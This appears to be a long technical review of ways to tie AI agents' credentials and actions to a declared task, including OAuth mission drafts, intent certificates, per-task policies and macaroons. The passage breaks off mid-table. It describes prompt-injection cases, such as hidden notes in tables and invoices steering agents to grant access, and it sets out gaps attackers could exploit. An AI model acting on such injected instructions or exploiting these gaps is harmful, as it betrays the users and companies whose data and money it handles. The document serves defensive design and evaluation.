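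Teleport, a product that manages access to servers and databases, can approve requests automatically based on the stated reason. A sample rule in Teleport's *Access Monitoring Rule Reference* approves a request if its reason contains the phrase "on-call". The accompanying text limits this to one role, but the sample's condition tests only the reason. The automatic approval counts as a single review, so an administrator can require more. Without further reviews, anyone who can submit a request could get access by typing "on-call". Teleport's rules can also test the requester's team and the time of the request, which are harder to fake. In GitLab's *Teleport Approver Workflow*, human approvers look for a link to an issue that explains why the person needs access now.

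Two newer tools use a declared task to restrict an agent's actions, but not the release of its credentials. *Permission isn't purpose*, by Sinha and Zaharia, describes Omnigent, an open-source system from the data company Databricks that is still in alpha. The user states the purpose of a session, the agent turns it into a policy, and a person approves the policy. Omnigent then checks every call against the policy, which the agent can't loosen.

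Their demonstration uses an agent that checks the quality of a customer table and posts a summary to a dashboard. The agent also has a tool for giving people access to tables, which it needs for other jobs. A note hidden in the table told it to give access to an outside auditor. The agent did so without the policy, but with the policy on, Omnigent refused that call, allowed the agent to read the table and asked a person to approve the summary before the agent posted it. The demonstration covers one attack, which the developers chose, and the injected action required a tool that the task didn't need. Sinha and Zaharia acknowledge that the policy doesn't control what data passes through permitted actions, so if an injection put customers' details into the summary, the person approving it would have to catch them.

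In Microsoft's *Intent-Based Authorization*, a tutorial for its agent governance toolkit, an agent submits a list of planned actions for approval. The sample agent plans to read a balance and transfer funds, but then tries to delete an account. The default setting, "soft_block", lets the deletion proceed, lowers the agent's trust score by 50 points and raises an alert. A company has to choose a stricter setting to block unplanned actions.

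## Approving a task once and issuing every token under it

Omnigent and Microsoft's toolkit can hold an agent to a declared task, but only on the agent's side, so the accounting system still receives an ordinary token with no task attached. Two proposals from 2026 put the task into the protocol that issues the tokens. A person approves the task once, and a server keeps the approval as a lasting record called a mission. The agent can get tokens under the mission only while it is active.

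The proposals differ in what the record contains. In *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026), a server turns the task into a fixed list of permissions before anyone approves it. In *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026), the task stays as plain text, and a server judges each later request against that text.

Like Hartman's broker, both proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, not standards. McGuinness's is a first version, dated July 6, 2026, and expires on January 7, 2027 unless it is updated. Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, published the mission proposal in April as an exploratory draft with no known implementations. It expired in October, but by then missions were already part of the main protocol draft, *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026). Version 11 of that draft is dated September 25 and expires on March 29, 2027.

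### Rich Authorization Requests

McGuinness builds on Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension that HashiCorp's Vault also uses. The extension adds an authorization_details field, which holds a list of structured entries. Each entry has a type that determines which other fields it can have. For example, a bank could define a payment type with fields for the amount, currency and recipient.

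The agent sends the entries it wants to the authorization server, which issues tokens. The server decides what to grant and lists the granted entries in its reply. It can also put them in the token so that the receiving service can enforce them. There is no central register of types, so the server and the service have to agree on what each type means.

These entries can express the quarter and the $500 ceiling, but not the task that needs them. McGuinness writes in *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile*, "RAR carries authority. It does not carry a task." An entry also exists only within its token. If the company cancels the reconciliation halfway through, OAuth has no object that connects all the tokens the agent obtained for it, so each one stays valid until it expires or is revoked individually.

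### The invoice task as a mission

McGuinness's own example is the invoice task. The agent begins by sending the authorization server a description called a mission intent.

| Field | Value in the example | Effect on permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Reconcile Q3 invoices and post adjustments under $500." | May guide the server's choice, but grants nothing by itself |
| Resources | The accounting system | No permission may cover any other system |
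| Constraints | Only third-quarter invoices; journal entries under $500 | May guide the server's choice |
| Success criteria | Every invoice reconciled; every adjustment refers to an invoice | None |
| Purpose | A code for reconciliation | None |
| Expiry | The end of 2026 | The server issues no tokens after this |
| Controls | The approver logs in with more than one factor; the server issues tokens at most 200 times | The server enforces both |

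The agent sends the intent directly to the server rather than through the user's browser, where someone could alter it. The server must still treat everything in the intent as an untrusted proposal.

The purpose code is for display and audit. It resembles the access purpose in Byun and Li's model, but McGuinness forbids the server to use it to create, widen or restrict permissions. The goal, which is free text, may influence them. This seems the wrong way round, since software can compare codes much more reliably than sentences, but it is tolerable because the goal takes effect before approval, and a person then sees the resulting permissions. Hartman is stricter and never lets the deciding software evaluate the agent's description.

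### From a goal to a list of permissions

In the example, the server derives two permissions from the intent.

| Action | Limit |
|---|---|
| Read invoices | Issued between July 1 and September 30, 2026 |
| Write journal entries | At most $500 each |

Even this short translation changes the task. The goal allows adjustments under $500, while a $500 ceiling presumably also allows one of exactly $500. The translation drops the rule that every adjustment must refer to an invoice, because success criteria can't affect permissions. The ceiling applies to each entry separately, so eighty adjustments of $499 would pass. McGuinness leaves running totals to an experimental companion draft.

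The server can arrive at such a list in two ways. In the first, the agent includes specific permissions in its intent and the server narrows them to fit company policy. For example, if the agent proposes every invoice action on all invoices from 2026, the server might only let it read invoices from the third quarter. Each permission the server grants must fall within one the agent proposed. The same intent under the same version of the policy must also give the same list, so an auditor can rerun the step and compare the results.

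If the agent proposes nothing specific, as in the invoice example, the server has to work out the permissions from the goal and the constraints. It could use a fixed table that maps reconciliation to reading invoices, or a language model. A model may misread the task or produce different lists for the same task. McGuinness therefore asks such a server to disclose that its results can vary, and to keep the inputs and the policy version for review. The draft allows generation from free text but calls it "the least portable and most semantically fraught option". It recommends narrowing where different vendors' systems need to agree.

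Narrowing is easier to audit, but the agent has to know what to ask for. An agent that proposes too little access will get stuck partway through the task, while any excess it proposes will be granted unless the policy blocks it or the approver notices.

Under either method, two companies' servers may derive different permissions from the same intent. McGuinness defends this as ordinary local policy, just as two companies may grant different access for the same scope. The draft standardizes the format of the resulting permission list, so any service that supports that format can read and enforce the list without interpreting the goal.

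Some tasks involve records that can't all be listed in advance. A company that wants an agent to reconcile one customer's ledger may not know which invoices the ledger contains. For such tasks, the draft recommends limits that apply to every record the agent might touch, such as a specific customer, a date range and a maximum amount.

### What the person approves

The draft requires the approval screen to show the derived permissions as well as the goal, because the server may have misread the goal and derived permissions that don't match it. The screen must also keep the server's list visibly separate from the agent's words. Otherwise an agent could write a goal that looks like a short, harmless list of permissions. If the permissions change while the approver is reading, the server has to ask for approval again.

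South and colleagues proposed something similar in 2025, with a language model drafting rules for the user to review. McGuinness adds a lasting record of the result. The approver may be the employee the agent works for, or a manager whom company policy allows to approve on the employee's behalf. The record names only one approver, so a company that wants two signatures has to collect the second separately.

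When the person approves, the server creates the mission and calculates two hashes:

intent_hash = H("mission-intent", issuer, intent)

authority_hash = H("mission-authority-set", issuer, permissions)

H is SHA-256, a standard hash function. Before hashing, the server puts the data into a fixed format so that spacing and field order don't affect the hash. The label at the start prevents anyone from passing off one hash as the other, and the issuer's address ties both hashes to the server that recorded the approval.

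The server keeps the hashes separate because different parties need the task and the permissions. The accounting system enforces the permissions and may never receive the task, while an auditor wants to know what the person agreed to. Suppose the company approves two missions that need to read the same invoices, one to reconcile the quarter and another to study a supplier's prices. If their lists of permissions are identical, their authority hashes will match and only their intent hashes will differ.

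Both hashes can only reveal later changes to the record. They don't show that the approver understood the list or that the screen displayed it correctly. A faulty screen could show narrower permissions than the server recorded, and neither hash would reveal the mismatch. Another companion draft adds a hash of the server's intended display, though McGuinness notes that this still doesn't prove what appeared on the screen.

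### Tokens that fit inside the mission

The agent can now ask for tokens. The example token lasts five minutes and contains the two permissions and a mission claim, made up of the mission's identifier, the address of the server that approved the mission, and the authority hash.

The accounting system checks the token's signature and enforces the permissions without contacting the server. If it doesn't recognize one of the limits, it must refuse the request, since ignoring a limit would widen the agent's access. An older system that reads only scopes would let the agent read invoices from any quarter. The company can configure a newer system to reject tokens that have no mission claim. Without that setting, an agent could bypass the mission by using an ordinary token with the same permissions.

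The mission claim includes neither the goal nor the intent hash. The accounting system can log the mission's identifier with each request, and an auditor can use it to look up the task. But apart from that identifier, nothing in the claim distinguishes a token for reconciliation from one for price research with the same permissions.

An agent can request a token with less access than the whole mission, for instance one that can only read. The server then applies the subset rule. A requested permission A fits inside an approved permission B if it meets three conditions:

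1. A covers only resources that B covers.
2. Every action in A is also in B.
3. A keeps every limit in B, with a value at least as tight.

A may add limits of its own, but it may not drop any.

| What the token would allow | Server's answer |
|---|---|
| Read invoices from August | Issue, because the dates are tighter |
| Read invoices from June to September | Refuse, because June is outside the approved dates |
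| Read invoices, with no dates | Refuse, because a missing limit counts as the widest possible one |
| Export third-quarter invoices | Refuse, because exporting isn't an approved action |
| Write entries of up to $100 | Issue |
| Write entries of up to €100 | Refuse, because the rule doesn't convert currencies |

The server can also derive a single permission for a family of actions. For example, "invoices.*" covers reading, exporting and any other action whose name begins with "invoices" and a dot. The approval screen has to show that the permission covers everything under that name, and McGuinness advises servers to treat it as high-risk.

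Applying the rule takes no judgment about the task, so anyone with the approved list can repeat the test. The rule also prevents a mission from growing. If the agent finds an unexplained payment and asks for access to payroll, the server has to refuse, because payroll isn't on the list. To get access, the agent needs someone to approve a new mission or a successor to the current one. The server would also refuse if an instruction hidden in an invoice led the agent to ask for payroll access, whatever reason the agent gave.

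Each time the server issues or renews a token, it also checks that the mission is still active. The employee, the approver or an administrator can revoke the mission without having any of its tokens, and it expires at the end of the year. Once the mission is revoked or expires, the server refuses to issue or renew tokens, although a token the agent already holds may work until it expires. The agent can't gain access by quoting the mission's identifier, which is only a reference.

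With five-minute tokens, the cap of 200 allows less than 17 hours of access in total over the example's eleven-week mission. A long reconciliation could use it up, and the agent would then need a new approval.

### Actions that the mission doesn't judge

McGuinness states that the draft does not verify whether each action serves the task. The server checks permissions when it issues a token, and the accounting system compares each call with those permissions. Neither check covers the agent's reason for the call, so an agent that read the quarter's invoices to learn a supplier's prices would pass both.

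An attacker who takes over the agent can't expand the mission, but is just as free to misuse what it allows. The list can't express a rule such as "may read secrets, may write documents, but not write secrets into documents", so the attacker could make the invoice agent copy one supplier's bank details into a journal entry that someone else can read.

For agents whose actions have serious consequences, McGuinness calls for a second layer, covered in a separate draft, that checks each action against the mission's limits just before it happens. In McGuinness's view, neither layer solves the further problem of verifying the agent's own account of its reasoning.

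### Judging each request against the approved text

Hardt's AAuth is a separate protocol, not an extension of OAuth. Every agent signs each request with its own key, which protects against stolen tokens much as DPoP does. AAuth also has an optional feature called missions. Hardt takes the idea from mission command, a military doctrine in which a commander sets an objective and its limits, then lets subordinates decide how to reach it.

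In the April draft, the agent proposes its mission in plain language, because it may not know which systems it will need. The example task is to research three competitors' pricing pages and write a comparison. A server called the Mission Authority reviews the proposal and can ask the agent questions or pass the decision to a person. It then returns an approved text, which may differ from the proposal. In the example, the approved text names the three competitors, links to the company's own prices and specifies a folder for the report.

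The SHA-256 hash of the approved text becomes the mission's permanent identifier, so nobody can rewrite the task later unnoticed. Two missions with identical text would share an identifier, so Hardt recommends adding something unique, such as the time.

Whenever the agent needs another system, it sends the Mission Authority its request and the hash. The Mission Authority decides whether the request fits the approved text, and Hardt lets it use rules, a language model or a person to decide. In the sample log, it grants a web search at 10:05 and write access to the shared documents at 10:07. If the agent asked for payroll access, the Mission Authority would probably refuse, because payroll has nothing to do with competitors' prices. It would have to judge this from the approved text, because there is no list of permitted systems to check.

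When a system belongs to another organization, that organization's server issues the token and can return a risk assessment with it, for example that a bulk export by an unfamiliar agent is high-risk. The Mission Authority evaluates the assessment against the mission before adding its own signature.

The September version gives the Mission Authority's job to a person server, which the user chooses. By default, the user makes the judgements, though the person server can delegate them to another server. The approved mission is now a small structured record. It must contain the agent's identifier, the time of approval and the description, and it can list an expiry date, tools and resources. The time of approval makes each hash unique.

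The two lists restrict the agent less than they appear to. The agent can request other resources during the mission, so the list of approved resources mainly records what the person agreed to at the start. The agent may use the approved tools without asking each time, but the protocol doesn't enforce that list. Hardt's new example is a trip to Japan for two adults on a budget of about $5,000, in which the agent must propose an itinerary before booking anything. The budget and the itinerary requirement appear only in the description, so they limit the agent only if whoever judges its requests applies them.

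The August version of Hardt's *AAuth Protocol* explains that missions are loose because they are meant for decisions that can't be reduced to preset rules. The person server therefore gives the mission, its history and the agent's justification to a human or an AI to decide. For example, a rule could check a hotel's price against a limit, but it would be harder to write one that determines whether a different hotel two blocks away still fits the trip.

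### A mission that builds up a history

The person server keeps a log of the agent's token requests and reasons, any questions about them, and the decisions. It checks this log when it evaluates the next request. The log could reveal a pattern that no single request shows, such as a reconciliation agent requesting access to one personnel database after another. However, the person server receives the token requests, not every call the agent makes with the tokens. The sample token lasts an hour, which is long enough for an agent to post many small adjustments without another request. The agent can also report its actions to the log, but those entries are reliable only if the agent reports them truthfully.

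An unexplained payment causes less trouble here than under McGuinness's rules. The agent can request payroll access and explain that the payment may have gone to a contractor. The user can ask why it needs the whole payroll, and the agent can answer or narrow its request. Hardt recommends at most five rounds of questions.

If the work itself has changed, the agent can submit an update, such as a note that the reconciliation now includes contractors. The person server may accept the update on its own or wait for the user to approve it. An accepted update gets its own hash in the log, while the original text and its hash stay the same, so existing tokens remain valid. An auditor therefore has to read the original and all the updates to know what the agent was allowed to do. The user decides when the mission is complete. The agent can only propose to end it, with a summary of what it did.

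This flexibility gives an attacker more opportunities. An instruction hidden in an invoice can't alter the approved text, but it can make the agent submit a persuasive justification or an update that sounds routine. Hardt requires the person server to mark the agent's words as the agent's own when asking for consent. The server also may not base a decision solely on those words if the service has provided its own description of the same operation. This stops an agent from describing a payroll export as a lookup of one contractor, but the agent can still give a false reason for wanting the export.

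### Tracing a request and proving that it was allowed

| | McGuinness | Hardt |
|---|---|---|
| Who interprets the task | The authorization server, whose list a person approves | The user, or a server acting for the user, by rules, a model or human review |
| When | Once, before approval | At approval and again at each request for a token |
| What the receiving service can check alone | Actions, dates, amounts and other limits in the token | The signature and the scopes in the token |
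| What an auditor can repeat | The subset test, and the derivation if the server narrowed a proposal | The hashes of the text and updates, and any decision made by a fixed rule |

McGuinness's *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer* reviews the April 13 version of Hardt's *AAuth Protocol*. An auditor can show that a request belonged to a particular mission, which McGuinness calls correlation. Showing containment, meaning that the request was within what the mission allowed, is harder when the mission is written in prose. Nobody can prove that a set of permissions falls within what a paragraph of prose allows, and two servers could read the same text and reach opposite decisions without either one breaking the protocol.

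McGuinness is promoting a competing design, but the objection is sound and also applies to the September version. The description still defines the mission, and the lists next to it don't limit what the agent may request. The receiving service gets the mission's hash but not its text, and even with the text it would still have to interpret the wording itself.

In McGuinness's design, though, proving containment shows only that a token for reading third-quarter invoices fits within the approved permissions, not that reading the invoices served the reconciliation. Hardt's person server at least checks the purpose each time the agent requests a new token, but its decision depends partly on what the agent says, and on a judgement that may differ the next time.

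Audits of the two designs therefore differ only in degree. If a language model allowed the agent into payroll, an auditor of an AAuth mission can read the approved text, the history and the justification, but can't count on the model to give the same answer again. If a model generates the list of permissions in McGuinness's design, it may not produce the same list again either, but it does this only once, and a person sees the list before the server issues any token. In AAuth, a model can make such decisions throughout the mission, and the user may have delegated the decisions to software.

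McGuinness accepts that plain text is the practical choice for now, because nobody has enough experience to say which fields a shared language for missions would need, and suggests that person servers next turn the approved text into permissions internally. In *Mission-Bound AAuth*, McGuinness also outlines how AAuth and OAuth could use the same mission record. A company that combined the two designs could automatically refuse anything outside the approved list and have the person server judge the rest. The agent would then need a new approval to reach payroll, and someone could still question an invoice request that the list allowed.

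## Working out permissions from what the user asked

In both mission proposals, the agent writes the first description of the task. Other systems start from the user's own message. For example, an employee types "Reconcile the third-quarter invoices and post adjustments under $500", and software turns that sentence into permissions before the agent does anything.

Turning a user's request into permissions is hard. Surapani and colleagues point out that "triage these tickets" expresses a goal, whereas a server needs the permitted operations, records, recipients and times specified. They consider this gap, rather than the token format, the unresolved problem.

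### The user's message as the only authority

In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang put a gateway between the agent and the company's data. The gateway reads the user's request and issues an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what that request justifies. Every call the agent then makes has to fit the certificate.

The gateway writes the certificate using only the authenticated user's message and a few trusted facts, such as the sender's identity. It treats everything else as untrusted, including attachments, web pages, the results of earlier calls, the agent's own replies and its long-term memory. The agent may use this untrusted material to plan its work, but not to authorize anything. An instruction hidden in an invoice can't add an export permission to the certificate, because the gateway never consults the invoice.

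Working out permissions from the employee's request is safer than asking the agent for a reason, since an attacker who controls the agent doesn't control what the employee typed. It requires software that keeps the employee's text separate from other text the agent reads, which Zhu and Wang assume is in place. An employee who pasted a supplier's email into the request might also bring in text written by an attacker.

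The certificate also covers only what the user expressed. An employee who asks for a reconciliation but really wants to find out what a rival supplier charges would still get a valid certificate for reconciling.

### What the certificate contains

Zhu and Wang advise against using one broad certificate for a task with several steps. The invoice agent would first get a certificate for reading, which might look like this, adapted from their sample.

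| Field | Value for the first step |
|---|---|
| Request | A hash of the employee's message |
| Holder | The employee, the agent, its key, the session and the message |
| Allowed actions | Read, summarize |
| Forbidden actions | Create, update, delete, export, administer |
| Records | Invoices dated July 1 to September 30 |
| Effects | Low risk only, with no exports or changes |
| Confidence | 0.86 |
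| Most permissive outcome | Execute immediately |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue |

The confidence score reflects how sure the software is that it understood the request. Posting adjustments would need a second certificate. For updates, deletions and exports, the gateway should wait until the user confirms the specific target, so the employee might have to approve a list of adjustments before the agent could post any.

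A certificate can narrow the agent's standing permissions but never widen them. The gateway works out what the agent's credential permits and then removes whatever the certificate doesn't:

tools shown to the agent = tools the credential permits ∩ tools the certificate permits

A bad certificate might hide a tool that the agent needs, but it can't reveal one that the company has withheld. Hiding a tool works better than telling the agent not to use it. If the agent still calls a hidden tool by name, the gateway blocks the call.

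An agent can still misuse a tool it can see. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, a user asks for a new entry of $23.50, which the agent might try to create as $2,350. The gateway therefore also checks each call. The type of action, the records, the date range, the number of items and the likely effect must all fit the certificate. If the gateway can't put a limit on the effect, it has to refuse the call or ask the user to clarify.

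When a call fits, the gateway may execute it, save it as a draft, ask for confirmation or run a preflight, which works out what the call would do and ties any approval to that exact call. The gateway never immediately executes a high-risk call or one that relies on a low-confidence certificate. The log links the request's hash to the certificate, the call and the outcome, so an auditor can follow the sequence without the gateway storing the message itself.

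### Allowed by policy but not by the request

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a mistake that affects all systems of this kind. Suppose company policy caps an agent's spending at $500 per transaction, and a user asks the agent to pay $100. A payment of $499 complies with the policy, but the user didn't authorize it.

The rule that certificates can only narrow permissions doesn't prevent this. If the gateway left the amount out of the certificate for posting adjustments, an agent with a standing limit of $50,000 could post a $40,000 adjustment. The certificate would still be narrower than the standing permissions, and the call would pass every check.

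Zhu and Wang therefore separate two guarantees. The agent can't exceed standing policy as long as all its calls go through the gateway. It also can't exceed the request, but only if the certificate is no broader than the request and the gateway never underestimates what a call will do. An auditor would miss the $40,000 adjustment by comparing certificates only with company policy, and would have to check what the employee asked for to find it.

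### Testing the certificates

Zhu and Wang first ran 176 synthetic tasks through OpenPort, their existing gateway, with and without certificates. Of these, 102 were legitimate and 74 were attacks or ambiguous requests. A script played the agent, so no language model took part. In the main comparison, the gateway used reference certificates that Zhu and Wang had written themselves.

| Result | OpenPort alone | With reference certificates |
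|---|---|---|
| Attack or ambiguous tasks with an unjustified high-risk tool visible or an unjustified action accepted | 74 of 74 | 0 of 74 |
| Unsafe actions completed | 0 | 0 |
| Legitimate tasks completed without review | 44 of 102 | 44 of 102 |
| Legitimate tasks that led to a draft or other review | 58 of 102 | 44 of 102 |
| Legitimate tasks that led to a request for clarification | 0 of 102 | 14 of 102 |

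The measure nearly guarantees the striking result in the first row, because a visible high-risk tool counts as a failure even if the agent doesn't use it, and OpenPort alone shows the agent every tool its credential covers. OpenPort alone also completed no unsafe actions, so the certificates couldn't lower that number. The test shows that the gateway can enforce a good certificate, but it can't show whether software can write one from a real request.

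A smaller scripted test of 12 tasks, seven of them attacks or ambiguous requests, tried hiding tools and checking calls separately. Two unsafe actions got through when the gateway only hid tools, and none did when it only checked calls. But checking alone left 33 unjustified high-risk tools visible across the 12 tasks, which gives an attacker more tools to target.

Zhu and Wang then asked three open-weight models to write certificates for 55 requests each. The models identified the right kind of action, such as a summary rather than an export, in 73% to 85% of cases, but identified the records the user meant in only 18% to 58%.

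The main experiment used the same three models to write the certificates and run the agents. Each model attempted 34 tasks three times, for 306 trials. In the 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the agents completed no unsafe actions, but the gateway accepted 40 drafts that went beyond the request. Zhu and Wang call this unsafe accepted authority, and its rate ranged from 0.0909 to 0.2727 depending on the model. The drafts did not affect the data, though a hurried reviewer could still approve one.

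In 24 of the 40 cases, the agent tried to create an entry for more than the user had specified, and the certificate had no limit tight enough to stop it. (Zhu and Wang write in one place that all 24 certificates lacked limits entirely, and in another that 15 did.) In the other 16, malicious tool descriptions made a harmful action look like creating an ordinary record. A separate set of 12 tasks gave a similar result. The gateway accepted nothing unsafe in six prompt injection trials, but accepted an unsafe draft in all three trials where the agent inflated an amount.

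In the 108 trials with legitimate requests, the agents completed no tasks without review. They produced 36 acceptable drafts, made 67 malformed calls, asked for clarification four times and once tried an unknown action. The malformed calls suggest that the agents' own errors caused many of the failures.

These figures also weaken the main safety result. Agents that can't complete a legitimate action are unlikely to complete an unsafe one, and OpenPort saves many changes as drafts even without certificates. Zhu and Wang didn't run the same models without certificates, so the experiment can't show how much the certificates contributed.

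When Zhu and Wang rescored the recorded trials with standardized amounts and record names and a tighter check, the number of unsafe drafts fell from 40 to zero, but the number of acceptable drafts also fell, from 36 to 15. They wrote the new rules after studying these failures, so the rules may work less well on new tasks.

### Matching scopes to the task

A company could also keep ordinary OAuth scopes and check whether each one fits the task. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from Cisco. A trusted proxy captures the user's message and sends it to both the agent and the authorization server. When the agent requests scopes, the server compares each one with the message and issues a token for those that fit. If a user asks for a list of search services and the agent also requests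 a scope for listing the company's subscriptions, the server should leave that scope out.

They compared two ways of judging whether a tool fits the task. In one, a model generates a description of the ideal tool, and software measures how closely the available tools' descriptions resemble it. In the other, a model is given the task and the requested tool and classifies the tool as suitable or not.

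To test them, El Helou and colleagues built a dataset called ASTRA from 12 servers that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. GPT-4o wrote 3,168 tasks, with equal numbers needing one, two and three tools. The researchers paired the tasks with correct and incorrect tool requests. Most of the incorrect requests were for another tool on the same server, which makes them harder to spot.

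On tasks with one tool, comparing descriptions was 77% accurate and wrongly refused almost half of the valid requests. Asking the model directly, again using GPT-4o, worked much better, but its performance fell as tasks needed more tools. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracy and recall, which is possible because the test had equal numbers of correct and incorrect requests.

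| Tools the task needs | Accuracy | Needed tools granted | Unneeded tools granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 99% | About 7% |
| Two | 86% | 82% | About 10% |
| Three | 72% | 57% | About 13% |

The errors compound because an agent usually needs all the tools. If the server grants each of three needed tools 57% of the time, and the decisions are independent, it grants all three about 19% of the time. El Helou and colleagues measured a similar effect when they combined the decisions for each task, with the rate of wrongly withheld access reaching 78%.

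The wording of the task mattered too. On Toucan, a public dataset, the model granted 86% of the needed tools even when tasks required three. El Helou and colleagues attribute the difference to Toucan's more explicit wording, which often lists the actions one by one, while an ASTRA task may only imply them. The invoice agent's need for payroll records would be hard to recognize for the same reason, because "reconcile the invoices" doesn't mention payroll. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do better.

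*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested programs that predict all the permissions a task needs before the agent requests any. The 100 test tasks came from a fictional company with 15 kinds of permission. A small model trained on 500 similar tasks granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of the test tasks and left out a necessary one in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, granted an unnecessary permission in 42% and left out a necessary one in 11%. Neither met the target Noyan had set in advance for a usable system, which was to leave out a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks.

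The extra permissions present the same problem as the $499 payment, because each one could be something the employee's department is allowed to do. Noyan also warns that the program will "faithfully over-grant" if an attacker has tampered with the task description.

Two other studies had better results on narrower problems. *SkillScope* (2026) judges individual actions in agent skills, which are reusable instructions for particular kinds of work. Of the actions it flagged as exceeding the user's task, 93.47% did exceed it, and it flagged 93.10% of all the actions that exceeded the task. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains an agent to give its helpers narrower access. In one case study, the agent divided a land boundary dispute among image, survey and legal analysts. It gave each analyst only the tools and files for its part, and the task still succeeded.

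### Writing a policy for each task

A language model can instead write a new policy for each request, limiting both which tools the agent can call and what those calls can contain. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, an early version built at Google. The model that writes the policy receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and context that a developer has chosen to trust, such as email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails or files. Ordinary software then enforces the policy, so a hijacked agent can't persuade it to make an exception.

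In their example, a user called Alice asks an agent to read her unread work emails and answer any that are urgent. The resulting policy forbids deleting emails and allows sending them under three conditions:

- Alice is the sender.
- The recipient has an address at her company.
- The subject contains the word "urgent".

Each rule comes with a written explanation that a person can review. The example also shows how a sensible policy can be both too strict and too permissive for the request. It would block a reply to an urgent email with the subject "Server down", but let the agent write to any colleague about anything as long as the subject contained the right word.

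Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 computer tasks that they had written, with five runs of each.

| Policy | Average number of tasks completed | Blocked the inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allowing everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbidding all changes | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column refers to a single attack, an email telling the agent to forward all messages about urgent security problems to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The exception illustrates one of the two limits that Tsai and Bagdasarian call fundamental. A policy writer that can't read untrusted text can't predict what such a task will require. The other limit is that a policy is only as good as the model's understanding of the user's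 preferences and the task.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, address the first limit with policies that depend on what the agent has already done. If a user asks for a refund to whoever sent money last week, the policy writer can't know the name or amount, but it can require the agent to read the transactions first and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount listed there. A policy for the invoice task could similarly require every adjustment to refer to an invoice the agent had read. McGuinness's example mission doesn't require this.

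If the user asks the agent to do the tasks on an online to-do list, Sapien first allows only a visit to that page, then writes the rest of the policy based on the page's contents. This is much stricter than allowing everything from the start, but anyone who can edit the list can add permissions. For conditions that ordinary code can't check, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, Sapien asks a language model a yes-or-no question. An attacker may fool that model, but the other limits still apply.

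The security test assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and could fool every model that read untrusted text. Tiffany and colleagues then looked for any sequence of calls allowed by the policy that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a simple list of allowed tools, which a model also wrote for each task.

| Test | Attacks | Blocked by the tool list | Blocked by Sapien |
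|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, with four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks with one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks with four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

AgentDojo's tasks are mostly short, and many of its attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. Toolathlon's tasks are longer, and Tiffany and colleagues wrote attacks on it that used the task's own tools and data. Those attacks are closer to an invoice agent misusing access it needs, and the tool list stopped only about a third of them.

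Overly loose policies accounted for 16% of the successful attacks on Toolathlon and 1.8% on AgentDojo. One common mistake was to name a file's folder but not the file itself, which let an attacker change other files in that folder. In more than 80% of the successful attacks on each benchmark, what the attacker wanted differed from what the user had asked for in meaning. For example, an attacker might want the agent to change a job candidate's rejection to "strong hire" in a summary the user had requested. The agent writes to the same file either way, and the test assumed that the attacker could fool any model checking the text.

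Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with Sapien than without a policy. They finished between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and 43 instead of 45 of the 80 runs on the smaller Toolathlon set. They also took longer, averaging 679 seconds per Toolathlon task with Sapien and 548 without. On AgentDojo, writing the policy often took longer than the rest of the work.

### Deriving the exact call

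Sharma and colleagues go further and have each service work out the exact call it should receive. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account. Chase reads the task and expects a call that transfers a quarter of the Citi balance to the user's Citi account. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100. It asks the user if the amount is $101 or the recipient is different.

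Chase needs evidence of the balance from someone other than the agent, so Citi signs the balance together with a record of where it came from. The agent passes this on but cannot alter it. Once a model has translated the task, the checks need no further judgement.

This could block the eighty fraudulent adjustments of $499. The accounting system might use the word "reconcile" to derive a rule that each adjustment must equal the difference between an invoice and its payment. The adjustments would then fail unless eighty invoices really did differ from their payments by $499.

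In tests, the system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 improper calls, which changed an amount or recipient, substituted a tool or skipped a condition. Sharma and colleagues assume that the task is unambiguous, so the perfect score applies to requests that determine the right call. Each service also has to see the task and needs a language model that translates it correctly. The researchers expect most translation errors to cause unnecessary questions instead of improper payments, because the service refuses any call it didn't derive from the task.

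Many real requests are less exact. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of "reply to Bob" when the inbox contains emails from two Bobs, one an attacker. Sapien would allow a reply to either. Tiffany and colleagues suggest asking the user to clarify before writing the policy, and Sharma and colleagues suggest having the agent restate the task for confirmation. For the invoice task, the software could ask whether "under $500" applies to each adjustment or to the total, since the employee's request could mean either.

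## Keeping the limits attached after the credential is released

A company decides what a request allows before the agent has done anything. The agent then holds the credential for minutes or hours, during which it may read something that changes what it does, or hand part of the work to another agent. The limits therefore have to stay attached to the credential, and some system has to check them at every use.

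### Conditions a holder can add but not remove

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token, called a macaroon, that carries its own conditions, called caveats. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a caveat and pass on the narrower version without contacting the service that issued it. Passing on a credential with fewer permissions than the original is called attenuation. In McGuinness's mission design, by contrast, a server has to issue each narrower token.

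The construction uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short value. Anyone with the key can recalculate the value, but nobody can work out the key from the value. Suppose the accounting system issues a macaroon to the company's credential broker. The broker adds two conditions for the invoice agent, and the agent adds a third before passing the macaroon to a helper agent.

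| Who acts | What they add | Signature |
|---|---|---|
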